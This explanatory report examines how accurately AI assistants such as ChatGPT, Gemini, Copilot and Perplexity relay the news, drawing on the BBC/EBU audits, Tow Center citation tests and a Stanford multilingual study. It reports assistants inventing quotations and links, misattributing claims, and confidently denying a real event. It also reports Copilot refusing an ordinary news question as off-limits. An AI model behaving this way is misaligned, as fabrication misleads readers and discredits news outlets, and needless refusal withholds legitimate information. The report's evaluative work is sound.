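# How accurately AI assistants relay the news, and what newsroom verification suggests for improving them

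## How an AI assistant answers a news question and what counts as an error

An AI assistant is a chatbot that answers questions in prose, usually after a web search. The best known are ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. People ask them about elections, wars and court cases much as they would type a question into a search engine. A search engine lists pages where the reader can see what a named outlet published, whereas an assistant returns paragraphs written by a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next). No editor checks those paragraphs before the reader sees them. Their accuracy depends on the pages the assistant found and on what the model did with them.

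### How many people get news this way

A minority of people use AI assistants directly for news, but the share is growing. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news habits every year. Its latest *Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026) draws on YouGov interviews with almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that 10% had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called it their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it was highest among people who already follow the news closely. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, noted that use in the UK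 and the US had not risen.

In *News Report 2026* (2026), the British media regulator Ofcom found that 21% of UK adults reported using AI tools for news. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, adds that Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults, that 13% had used ChatGPT for news, and that 37% of people aged 25 to 34 had used an AI tool for news. Much of the gap between Ofcom's 21% and the Reuters Institute's 10% probably comes from the questions. Ofcom asks about the past month, the Reuters Institute about the past week. Ofcom also reworded its survey in 2025 so that people would count news they had come across without looking for it, and reported consumption then rose on every platform.

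Neither figure includes everyone who reads AI-written answers. In a separate nine-country survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in search engines in the previous week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*), though many of those answers had nothing to do with news. Google turns off its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, but the Reuters Institute found that they still appear for background questions about the same events.

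Many people also ask chatbots background questions. Among those who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, 35% ask for the latest news, and a third ask whether a news source is reliable.

### From question to cited answer

In mid-2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, had journalists put 30 core questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Staff at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the failures into types and gives examples of each. The companies have since replaced most of the models involved, so the examples show kinds of failure but tell us little about how often today's assistants fail. Answers to one of the 30 questions, "Should I worry about the bird flu?", went wrong at enough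 different points to illustrate the whole process of answering a news question.

The language model inside an assistant learned from text published before a certain date, known as the cutoff. Bird flu case counts and orders to keep poultry indoors can change within a week, so a model working from its training alone would describe the situation as it was some months ago, as fluently as if the information were current. To answer from newer information, the assistant can search for pages and select passages from them, a process called retrieval. It does not always do so. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini gave no NOS link, saying the fact was too widely known to need one. That did no harm because the fact had held for decades, but skipping the search risks errors when facts can change overnight.

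If the assistant searches, it must first turn the question into search terms. "Should I worry about the bird flu?" doesn't include a country or date, so the assistant must supply them or search without them. Gemini's answer to a BBC journalist relied mostly on pages from the US Centers for Disease Control for its list of symptoms, although a page from Britain's National Health Service covered six of them. A query without the reader's country would produce that result, though nobody outside Google can see the query. A question's slant can carry over too. NOS staff noticed that answers to "Is climate change getting better?" seemed to follow the question's framing.

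A search index then returns a list of pages ranked partly by how well they match the query, and a page that matches well can be old or unreliable. Copilot's bird flu answer described a vaccine trial as under way in Oxford and linked to a BBC page from 2006. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity linked to the Dutch satirical site De Speld without identifying it as satire. In one answer about Greenland, Gemini cited a shared Gemini conversation.

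An assistant typically passes the model only selected passages from the pages it finds, which may leave out words that limit a claim, such as those in the headline, the dateline or a note on method. ChatGPT's answer gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", when that was the figure for the UK alone. Either a passage cut off from its heading or a sloppy paraphrase of a complete passage could cause that mistake, and the finished answer does not show which did.

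The model then writes an answer using the retrieved passages, the wording of the question and what it learned in training, and readers can't see which parts came from which source. ChatGPT's bird flu answer named Shropshire and parts of Dorset as areas with prevention zones where farmers had to keep poultry indoors. The zone actually covered all of England, Scotland and Wales, the places named had no such indoor order on that date, and the BBC article that the answer cited contained none of this. Such errors can happen even when retrieval works well. In May 2025 the Swedish-language service of Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. It answered Francis, although the page it cited reported that Francis had died and that Leo XIV had succeeded him.

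Finally, the assistant links its answer to sources. Depending on the design, the model adds the links as it writes, or a separate program adds them afterwards by matching sentences to pages. Neither method guarantees that the page supports the sentence beside it. Gemini gave each of 11 bird flu symptoms its own link, for a total of 20 sources in the answer, when one page would have covered the main symptoms. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that Gemini had linked to NRK articles that never existed, and worried that readers would suspect NRK of quietly deleting them.

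### Kinds of error

Yezza and colleagues list 38 ways an answer can fail, including being in the wrong language. Five broader classes cover most of the failures that affect accuracy.

A distortion is a claim that changes what the source says, for example by dropping a qualifier, shifting a date or altering a figure. Perplexity's answer to a question from the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT stated that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. One source had described him as ruling Russia for 25 years, but he was prime minister for four of those years.

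Misattribution credits a claim or quotation to a person, outlet or page that did not make it. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called the country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the quotation to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named Svyrydenko. News organisations are especially sensitive to being credited with claims they did not make. Gemini's answer about Viktor Orbán listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, but the criticism was not SVT's.

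Invention means giving a detail, quotation or link that exists in no source. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer quoted the Unite union and the city council. Neither quotation was in the pages it cited, and one appeared under the heading "Key quotes".

An answer can match its source and still be wrong because the source is out of date. In answer to a question from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden was not one of them. It had correctly relayed a 2023 CBC article, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. People often confuse faithfulness to a source with accuracy, and a grader who only compares answers with the pages they cite will miss this kind of error.

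Missing context can make an answer misleading even when its numbers match the source. The Flemish broadcaster VRT found that ChatGPT had reported climate change intensifying 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but only 29 of the events had enough data to judge. The share was therefore 25 of 29, or 86%, while a reader of the answer would calculate 11%.

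Some errors could fit more than one class. ChatGPT's answer to a question about tariffs quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the dispute a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several outlets had paraphrased him as denouncing a stupid trade war, and the evaluator at Radio-Canada thought the error probably began there. A grader could call the quotation an invention, since Trudeau never spoke those words in that order. Yezza and colleagues class it as an altered quote, not a fabricated one, because he did say something close. Two careful graders could therefore agree on the facts and still count different numbers of inventions.

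### What an error rate counts

The choice of unit can change the reported error rate tenfold, while disagreements over labels change it only a little. Suppose a grader checks ten answers, each containing ten factual claims, and finds five false claims. The claim-level error rate, the share of individual claims that are wrong, is 5%. The item-level error rate, the share of answers with at least one error, is 50% if the false claims fall in five different answers and 10% if they all fall in one. Longer answers raise the item-level rate even when they are written just as carefully, because each extra sentence could contain an error. Converting one rate into the other requires information about answer length and how errors cluster, which many audits don't publish.

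Citations need to be counted separately. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support a statement. When NRK asked Perplexity how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, it listed 19 links and referred to three of them in the text. If a grader counts the whole list, precision cannot be higher than 3 in 19, about 16%, even if every sentence in the answer is correct. In Copilot's NATO answer, by contrast, a link supports a false statement.

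In the BBC and EBU audit, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The trade magazine Advanced Television (2026), in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, reported that 45% of answers had a significant issue of some kind, 31% had sourcing problems and 20% had accuracy problems. The 20% is the relevant figure for how often the assistants got the facts wrong, but headlines use the 45%. The sourcing and accuracy figures add up to 51%, which is more than the 45% of answers with any significant issue, so at least 6% of answers must have had both problems.

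Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the facts are not known. It is often the right response to a developing story, but assistants also refuse questions they could answer. Copilot declined to discuss the Frosta case, in which patients in a small Norwegian town accused a doctor of abuse. It called the subject off-limits, although the case had been among the biggest stories in Norway for a year. The error rate depends on how unanswered questions are counted. If an assistant gets 100 questions, answers 60 and makes errors in six of those answers, its error rate is 10% of the answers given or 6% of the questions asked. If unanswered questions count as failures, the rate is 46%.

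The last choice, how severely to rate a fault, depends most on judgement. In the BBC and EBU audit, the most serious rating journalists could give was "significant issue", meaning a fault that could materially mislead the user. Some ratings are easy, such as the one for Copilot's account of the 2006 vaccine trial, which the BBC evaluator called grossly inaccurate. Others are more debatable. ChatGPT's answer about Marine Le Pen said that Jordan Bardella, her successor as party leader, lacked experience, while the source had suggested that he lacked preparation. The evaluator at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered the difference very relevant, but another editor might have accepted it.

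A serious failure is not necessarily a dangerous one, either. When the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked why eastern Germans vote for the far-right party AfD, ChatGPT replied with a guide to restaurants in Kyiv. That answer was useless, but it is unlikely to have misled anyone. The seven bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe" were more likely to mislead, because they looked like an ordinary statistic and readers had no reason to check it.

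## Audits in which journalists graded the answers

The BBC and EBU audit that supplied most of the examples above grew out of a smaller one that the BBC ran alone. In both, staff asked assistants about the news, and journalists marked the answers against a list of criteria. How reliable the results are depends largely on who did the marking.

### The BBC's first audit

In December 2024 BBC staff put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each to use BBC News sources where possible. Journalists with expertise in each topic found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some fault in nine in ten (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues, at more than 60%, and Perplexity the lowest, at just above 40%. The BBC published the results in February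 2025.

Many of the faults were plain mistakes. Gemini's answer on vaping stated that Britain's National Health Service recommends other ways to quit smoking, but the service does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit. Copilot got the number of prisoners released early in the UK wrong by a factor of three. ChatGPT still listed Ismail Haniyeh as a Hamas leader in December 2024, five months after his assassination (Owen, 2025). Nearly a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). DW, Germany's international broadcaster, took part in the later study.

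The BBC's journalists also checked the 62 answers that quoted BBC articles, and found eight quotations that differed from the article or did not appear in it. The BBC described this as 13% of quotations, but by Tobitt's account 62 is the number of answers. One answer can contain several quotations, so the error rate per quotation was probably lower.

### The 22-broadcaster study

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested whether these results held in other countries and languages. The organisers drew up 30 core questions from real audience searches and kept the ones on which the most broadcasters had published. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions and four asked them in English. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' software from their websites lifted the block while they collected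 answers.

The participating organisations collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, in 14 languages, starting a new chat for every question. They used the free version of all four assistants with default settings. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. The Finnish broadcaster Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the number of sets to 23, each with up to 120 answers. After the organisers removed refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to grade, 2,709 remained. In all, 271 journalists graded these answers, along with 353 answers to optional local questions that the headline figures leave out.

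The journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The most common significant issues were with sourcing (31% of answers), accuracy (20%) and context (14%), and 6% of answers presented opinion as fact. Among answers that drew on the broadcaster's own reporting, 6% added a judgement that was not in the source, which the EBU calls editorialization.

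The table gives the share of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The factual accuracy figures exclude errors in quotations. These figures and some of the others come from dividing the EBU's published counts.

| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
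| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Quotations (only answers that contain one) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |

Copilot's weakness was context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because it wrote the shortest answers of the four.

### Why Gemini came last

Gemini had the highest share of answers with a significant issue because of its sourcing, but it made the fewest significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue drops from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing issue from 31% to 18%.

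Two problems raised Gemini's rate of significant sourcing failures. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page, which the EBU counted as a significant sourcing failure even if the text was accurate. In 54% of its answers, it credited information to an outlet wrongly or in a way that readers could not check, which no other assistant did in more than 4% of its answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini set out the main factors "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC. An answer to NPR, the American public radio network, likewise credited NPR but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR.

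The request at the start of each question may have caused some of this. The EBU suspects that Gemini was trying to comply by naming the outlet without linking to its articles. People who ask a question without naming an outlet might see missing links far less often. All the assistants also gave links more reliably in English. When the BBC graded its own set of answers, only one answer from any assistant lacked a link, but 47% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues. Missing links therefore cannot fully explain these issues.

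Gemini's lead on factual accuracy may also be partly due to its answers, which several broadcasters found shorter than those of ChatGPT and Perplexity, since shorter answers leave less room for error.

### Quotations

Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation. The journalists found a significant problem with the wording or attribution in 128 of these, which is 12% of the answers with quotations and about 5% of the whole sample. These are probably the most reliable figures in the study, because a grader can check a quotation word for word against its source.

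Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham refuse collectors' strike contained an altered quotation as well as the two invented ones, which the BBC could not find anywhere. Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, had said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". In Perplexity's version, still inside quotation marks, they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of that size "without any compensation". Perplexity kept the speaker, the sum and the general complaint but changed almost all of her words. A reader could not tell the altered quotation from the invented ones without opening the links.

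Altered wording can also change the meaning. The German broadcaster ZDF had quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's answer about Türkiye changed the end of that sentence to "remain unmet". Parliament had refused to negotiate the criteria, but the altered quotation is a judgment on Türkiye's progress. The answer also did not name the speaker.

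Copilot used quotations least often and had the lowest error rate for them, at 4%, while Gemini had the highest, at 20%. The overall rate of 12% is close to the 13% in the BBC's first audit, but the samples differ too much to show whether accuracy had changed.

### Which questions failed most

The EBU ranked the 30 questions by how often the answers had significant issues other than sourcing. "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had the highest rate, at 48%, followed by the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake (47%), why the US bombed Yemen (46%) and how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs (46%). The rate was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and lowest, at 9%, for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each question had only about 90 graded answers, so differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between 9% and 48% is far too large to be due to chance.

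Changing figures caused much of the trouble with answers about the earthquake. Early on, the United States Geological Survey had published a model's estimate that between 10,000 and 100,000 people might have died. Perplexity's answer to the Italian broadcaster Rai gave that range and added that the figures had not been officially confirmed, as though they were a count awaiting confirmation. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE explained that a correct answer would have included the model's 35% probability that the toll lay in that range. Yle's staff noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into a single account.

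Other answers failed because of whose account the assistant relayed. When Radio-Canada asked about the tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

The assistants sometimes got even simple questions wrong when the facts had changed recently. Like ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as Pope more than five weeks after he died on 21 April 2025. ChatGPT's answer to Yle linked one of its claims about Francis to Wikipedia's article on Yle. Copilot's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS named Francis as the current Pope and then gave the date of his death. Gemini's answer to NOS also named Francis, had no links and advised the reader to search the NOS websites for articles about "Pope Francis".

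All three answers contain the same factual error, but probably for different reasons. Copilot's answer included the date that contradicts its first sentence, so the model had the right information but failed to reconcile the two. Gemini's answer reads as if the model relied on its training without searching, though nobody outside Google can confirm that.

### Confidence and refusals

Assistants rarely declined to answer. Across the core and local questions, the broadcasters counted 17 refusals in 3,113 attempts (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first audit. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also saw refusals fall in its own tests.

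Fewer refusals could raise error rates, since an assistant that used to decline a hard question may now get it wrong. The effect here can only have been small, because even if the assistants had made a serious error on every question they would once have refused, the rate would have risen by less than three percentage points.

The tone of the answers worried the broadcasters more. When Yle asked in Finnish why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini's answer denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned on a planned eight-day trip. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP received much the same reply, which also listed misinformation among the possible causes of the user's "confusion".

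Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, but it told GPB that, according to the website, he had not made one.

A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have written that nobody yet knew. OpenAI researchers cited by the EBU argue that models guess because training and testing usually give them credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty.

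### Did the assistants improve?

Only the BBC took part in both audits, so only its results can be compared. Its journalists graded 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025, the second set including answers to local questions. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. If the answers are independent, chance could explain a difference of about eight points between samples of these sizes, so the 14-point fall is probably real.

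The gains were uneven. Gemini's accuracy failures fell from 46% to 25% of its answers, and its context failures from 36% to 5%. Copilot's sourcing failures fell from 27% to 10%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve in accuracy. Across all four assistants, accuracy failures fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Two changes in method complicate the comparison. The BBC used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro in December 2024 but free versions in 2025, so if the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the progress. The 2025 organisers also had to settle their questions well in advance so that 22 broadcasters could use them. That left fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, so the later test was probably easier, which would overstate the progress.

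### How far the grades can be trusted

The EBU's organisers took their questions from real searches and ignored difficulty when choosing them, which fairly answers the common objection that the questions were designed to make assistants fail. The broadcasters also opened their websites to the assistants. Owen reports that the BBC had done the same for its first audit by changing its robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated visitors may read. Assistants may not have access to those pages at other times, so in this respect the audits were easier for them than everyday use.

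The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources is harder to defend as typical of everyday use, because most people do not phrase questions that way. It let each newsroom see how assistants treated its own reporting, as intended. But it may have produced many of Gemini's empty credits, and it gave the assistants more chances to attribute to a broadcaster things it had not said. The accuracy figures are less affected, although steering an assistant towards one outlet could also change which facts it finds.

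The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result. Publishers fear losing readers to AI summaries, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media groups suing OpenAI over copyright. The organisers hid which assistant had written each answer, which protects the ranking of the four against favouritism. However, every grader knew that a machine had written the text, so a general dislike of AI answers could still have lowered their scores.

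An outlet's own staff can spot some errors that outsiders might miss. An SVT editor knows for certain that SVT never criticised Orbán, for example, but also has more reason than an outsider to call the mistake significant.

Some newsrooms probably graded more strictly than others. The organisers gave graders written and video briefings with worked examples, and project teams rechecked every "significant" rating. The recheck could remove false alarms but would not catch errors that graders had missed. The EBU does not report how often two journalists grading the same answer agreed.

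The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with accuracy failures from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster had about 120 answers, so chance would typically move its overall result by up to nine points either side of the average. Differences in how well assistants handle each language may explain some of the remaining variation, but not all of it. DW and the BBC both asked their questions in English, yet DW reported significant issues in 53% of its answers and the BBC in 37%. The BBC's figure includes local questions, so the two sets were not identical, but a gap that size suggests that the graders or the outlets' websites made a difference. The EBU says that graders' different readings of the scale probably contributed, and warns against ranking countries or languages.

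Neither audit included answers written by people. The organisers could have asked journalists for short replies to the same 30 questions and mixed them in unlabelled. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many of the faults are specific to AI and how many a strict editor would find in any short summary of a complicated story. This matters most for the 81% of answers with at least a minor issue, and least for outright errors such as naming a dead Pope as the current one or inventing a quotation. The EBU concedes that all news organisations occasionally make errors of the same type, but argues that they have procedures for finding and correcting them.

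The small number of questions also limits how far the results generalize. All 2,709 answers respond to the same 30 questions, many of them about Trump, Musk or the war in Ukraine. A set with more questions like the one about the World Cup would have produced a much lower total.

Even the 20% figure for accuracy therefore depends on judgement, and the true rate for the free assistants of mid-2025 could be several points higher or lower.

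### The broadcasters' case and the companies' replies

Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy in its first audit but perhaps not so much. After the larger study, Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director-general, called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". The broadcasters want AI companies to publish their own accuracy results by language and market, and to give publishers more control over how their work is used. They are also pressing regulators to act. They are concerned in part about their reputations, because BBC research found that audiences hold news organisations partly responsible for an assistant's mistakes.

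The companies have said little about the findings. In February 2025 OpenAI told the BBC that it helps ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users find quality journalism through summaries, quotes, links and attribution. When the larger study came out, Reuters asked the companies for comment, but its report, carried by Deccan Herald, relied on earlier statements. Google had welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to solve the problem of invented information. Perplexity claimed on its website that one of its "Deep Research" modes had 93.9% factual accuracy, which is weak evidence about the accuracy of the free default version that the journalists graded.

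Repeating the audit takes a lot of time. Participants told the EBU that checking a single answer could take several hours. By the time the study appeared in October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's free default. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, as Advanced Television reported, it was still citing the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva, though the answers behind them were by then more than a year old.

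## Tests built from articles with known answers

The BBC and EBU audits relied on journalists' judgement. Researchers can rely less on judgement by starting from a published article, asking a question it answers, and comparing the assistant's reply with the text. Such tests are easier to run in large numbers and in several languages. They measure less, though, because a reply can give the right date but omit why it mattered.

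### Tracing an excerpt to its article

In February 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. They picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each one and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article among Google's first three results. They ran 1,600 queries in total, using ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek Search, Grok 2 and a beta version of Grok 3.

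*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, found that AI search tools got more than 60% of queries wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The rates differ partly because some tools declined to answer more often than others. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, while ChatGPT never declined, naming the wrong article for 134 of its 200 excerpts and expressing doubt in only 15 replies. Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) and Grok 3 ($40 a month) identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts but also got more wrong, mainly because they gave definite answers where the free versions declined.

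These figures do not measure how often assistants get the news wrong. The researchers acknowledge that few readers ask a chatbot to trace a paragraph, and they ran each query only once. The task also suits a conventional search engine, which can match a string of words exactly, whereas an assistant's search terms may leave out the wording that identifies the article. Still, most of the tools named a source whether or not they had found the right one.

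### Dead links and republished copies

More than half of the replies from Gemini and Grok 3 contained an invented or broken web address. Grok 3 produced 154 links to error pages in 200 queries. Grok 2 often linked to an outlet's home page instead of the article, and DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

Other links worked but led to a copy of the article. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet Perplexity Pro cited republished versions for three of the ten Tribune excerpts. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News for a USA Today article, although USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler (the program that collects web pages). A copy normally contains the same facts, so the harm falls mostly on the publisher, which loses the credit and the visit. Readers may also miss corrections made after the article was copied.

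Later measurements found fewer dead links, but on different tasks. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers to research questions. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of the address. Across ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were counted as invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of those addresses may once have been real.

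In a separate set of 168,021 links, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 per question, of which 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, of which 4.2% were dead. Questions about journalism had some of the fewest dead links. All these rates are far below Grok 3's in the Tow Center test, but Rao and colleagues did not test Grok, and the Tow Center asked for the address of one particular article, which is harder than citing whatever pages a search returns.

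A working link may not support the sentence beside it. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes a study of Google's AI Overviews in which about one claim in nine had no support in the page it cited. At that rate per claim, an answer with five claims would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, if such claims fell at random.

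Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, came closer to ordinary use by asking about events without quoting the articles. They based their questions on 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets published in February 2026, and tested a cheaper model from each of four companies with web search on: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. When the question mentioned only the topic, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

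When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, between 74% and 97% of answers named it, depending on the model. Bridgman and Owen conclude that poor crediting is a design choice. The rise in naming is less impressive than it looks, because the assistant only had to repeat the outlet's name from the question. Links are harder to produce that way. Grok's linking rate rose from 45% to 91% and ChatGPT's from 29% to 59%, while Gemini's and Claude's stayed close to their initial 69% and 66%.

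### Same-day questions in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested whether assistants could find facts in the day's news. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, collected the top 15 articles every day from 9 to 22 February 2026 from each of six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 questions per service per day, each with five possible answers. Six assistants answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, for a total of 12,600 answers.

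The questions asked about details, such as what had cut short the first fuelling rehearsal for NASA's Artemis II Moon mission. The correct answer was a hydrogen leak, and the wrong options included bad weather and trouble with the capsule's life support. The researchers designed the wrong options to be plausible, for instance by using a figure close to the correct one or a fact about somebody else.

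The table gives each assistant's accuracy, the share of its answers that cited any source, and the share that cited the BBC.

| Assistant | Accuracy, all services | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Hindi | Cited any source | Cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
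| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

The average was 88%. Gemini 3 Flash made one error in about 22 questions and GPT-5 one in about seven. These scores are a large advance on those from RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly English-language news quizzes. The best search-equipped systems scored about 60% on that test in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is rough.

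Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and came first, by 0.6 points. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that writing the questions could have given it an advantage of at most about one point, which could account for its lead over Grok 4 but not for GPT-5's ten-point deficit. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.2, in December 2025, but Grok 4 was slightly older than GPT-5 and did much better.

The researchers used the developer interface, and the consumer apps may behave differently. They also did not have human readers answer the same questions. Some BBC readers would surely have missed a few of these details, so a perfect score is not the natural standard.

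### Without the answer options

People who ask ChatGPT about the news don't give it five possible answers to choose from. These options help the assistant, which can rule some out or recognise a figure it would not have produced unaided. To measure this effect, the researchers asked the questions from one day (6 April 2026) with and without the options and compared 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 70% without them, so the error rate more than doubled.

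The ranking of the six assistants did not change. GPT-4o mini lost the most, about 22 points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost the least, about 11. However, the Gemini result covers only four of the six languages and leaves out Hindi.

Three language models graded the open answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Pro, was also among the assistants tested. The judges accepted paraphrases and close rounding but marked answers such as "I could not find this" as wrong. That makes sense in a test of retrieval, but it means that the 30% includes some replies that would not have misled anyone.

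Even the open questions were easier than real ones in other respects. Each gave the date and described the event precisely, whereas a reader might ask only "What happened with the NASA rocket?" The test questions also had true premises. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell much further when the researchers built a false statement into each question.

### Lower accuracy in Hindi

Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five services, and every assistant did worst in Hindi. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about two and a half points of English, so a general weakness outside English does not fully explain the Hindi result. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the error rate of the five stronger assistants at about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere.

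The assistants wrote fluent Hindi, so the researchers blame the search step. In their account, an assistant that fails to find the Hindi article falls back on an English page about the same subject. The citations support this only weakly. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations, and Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi outlet, received 2.2%. The wrong answers are better evidence. Assistants from four different companies often chose similar ones, which suggests a shared weakness in searching Hindi pages.

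Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi carried more stories about local events, transport and education, subjects on which the assistants did worse in every language. When the researchers compared stories on similar subjects, the gap was smaller but remained. They also sent every query from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location, so a reader in Delhi might get more Hindi pages and better answers.

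### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

Journalists in the EBU audit could see that an answer was wrong but mostly had to guess why. Suzgun and colleagues tried to sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

| Kind of error | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: little or no relevant material found | 581 | 39% |
| Source divergence: a related source with different facts | 490 | 33% |
| Right information, but an answer in the wrong form | 137 | 9% |
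| The model's own reasoning replaced the evidence | 123 | 8% |
| A fact attached to the wrong person, group or place | 67 | 4% |
| Right source, misread | 49 | 3% |
| Dates or periods confused | 27 | 2% |
| A qualifier dropped or misapplied | 23 | 2% |

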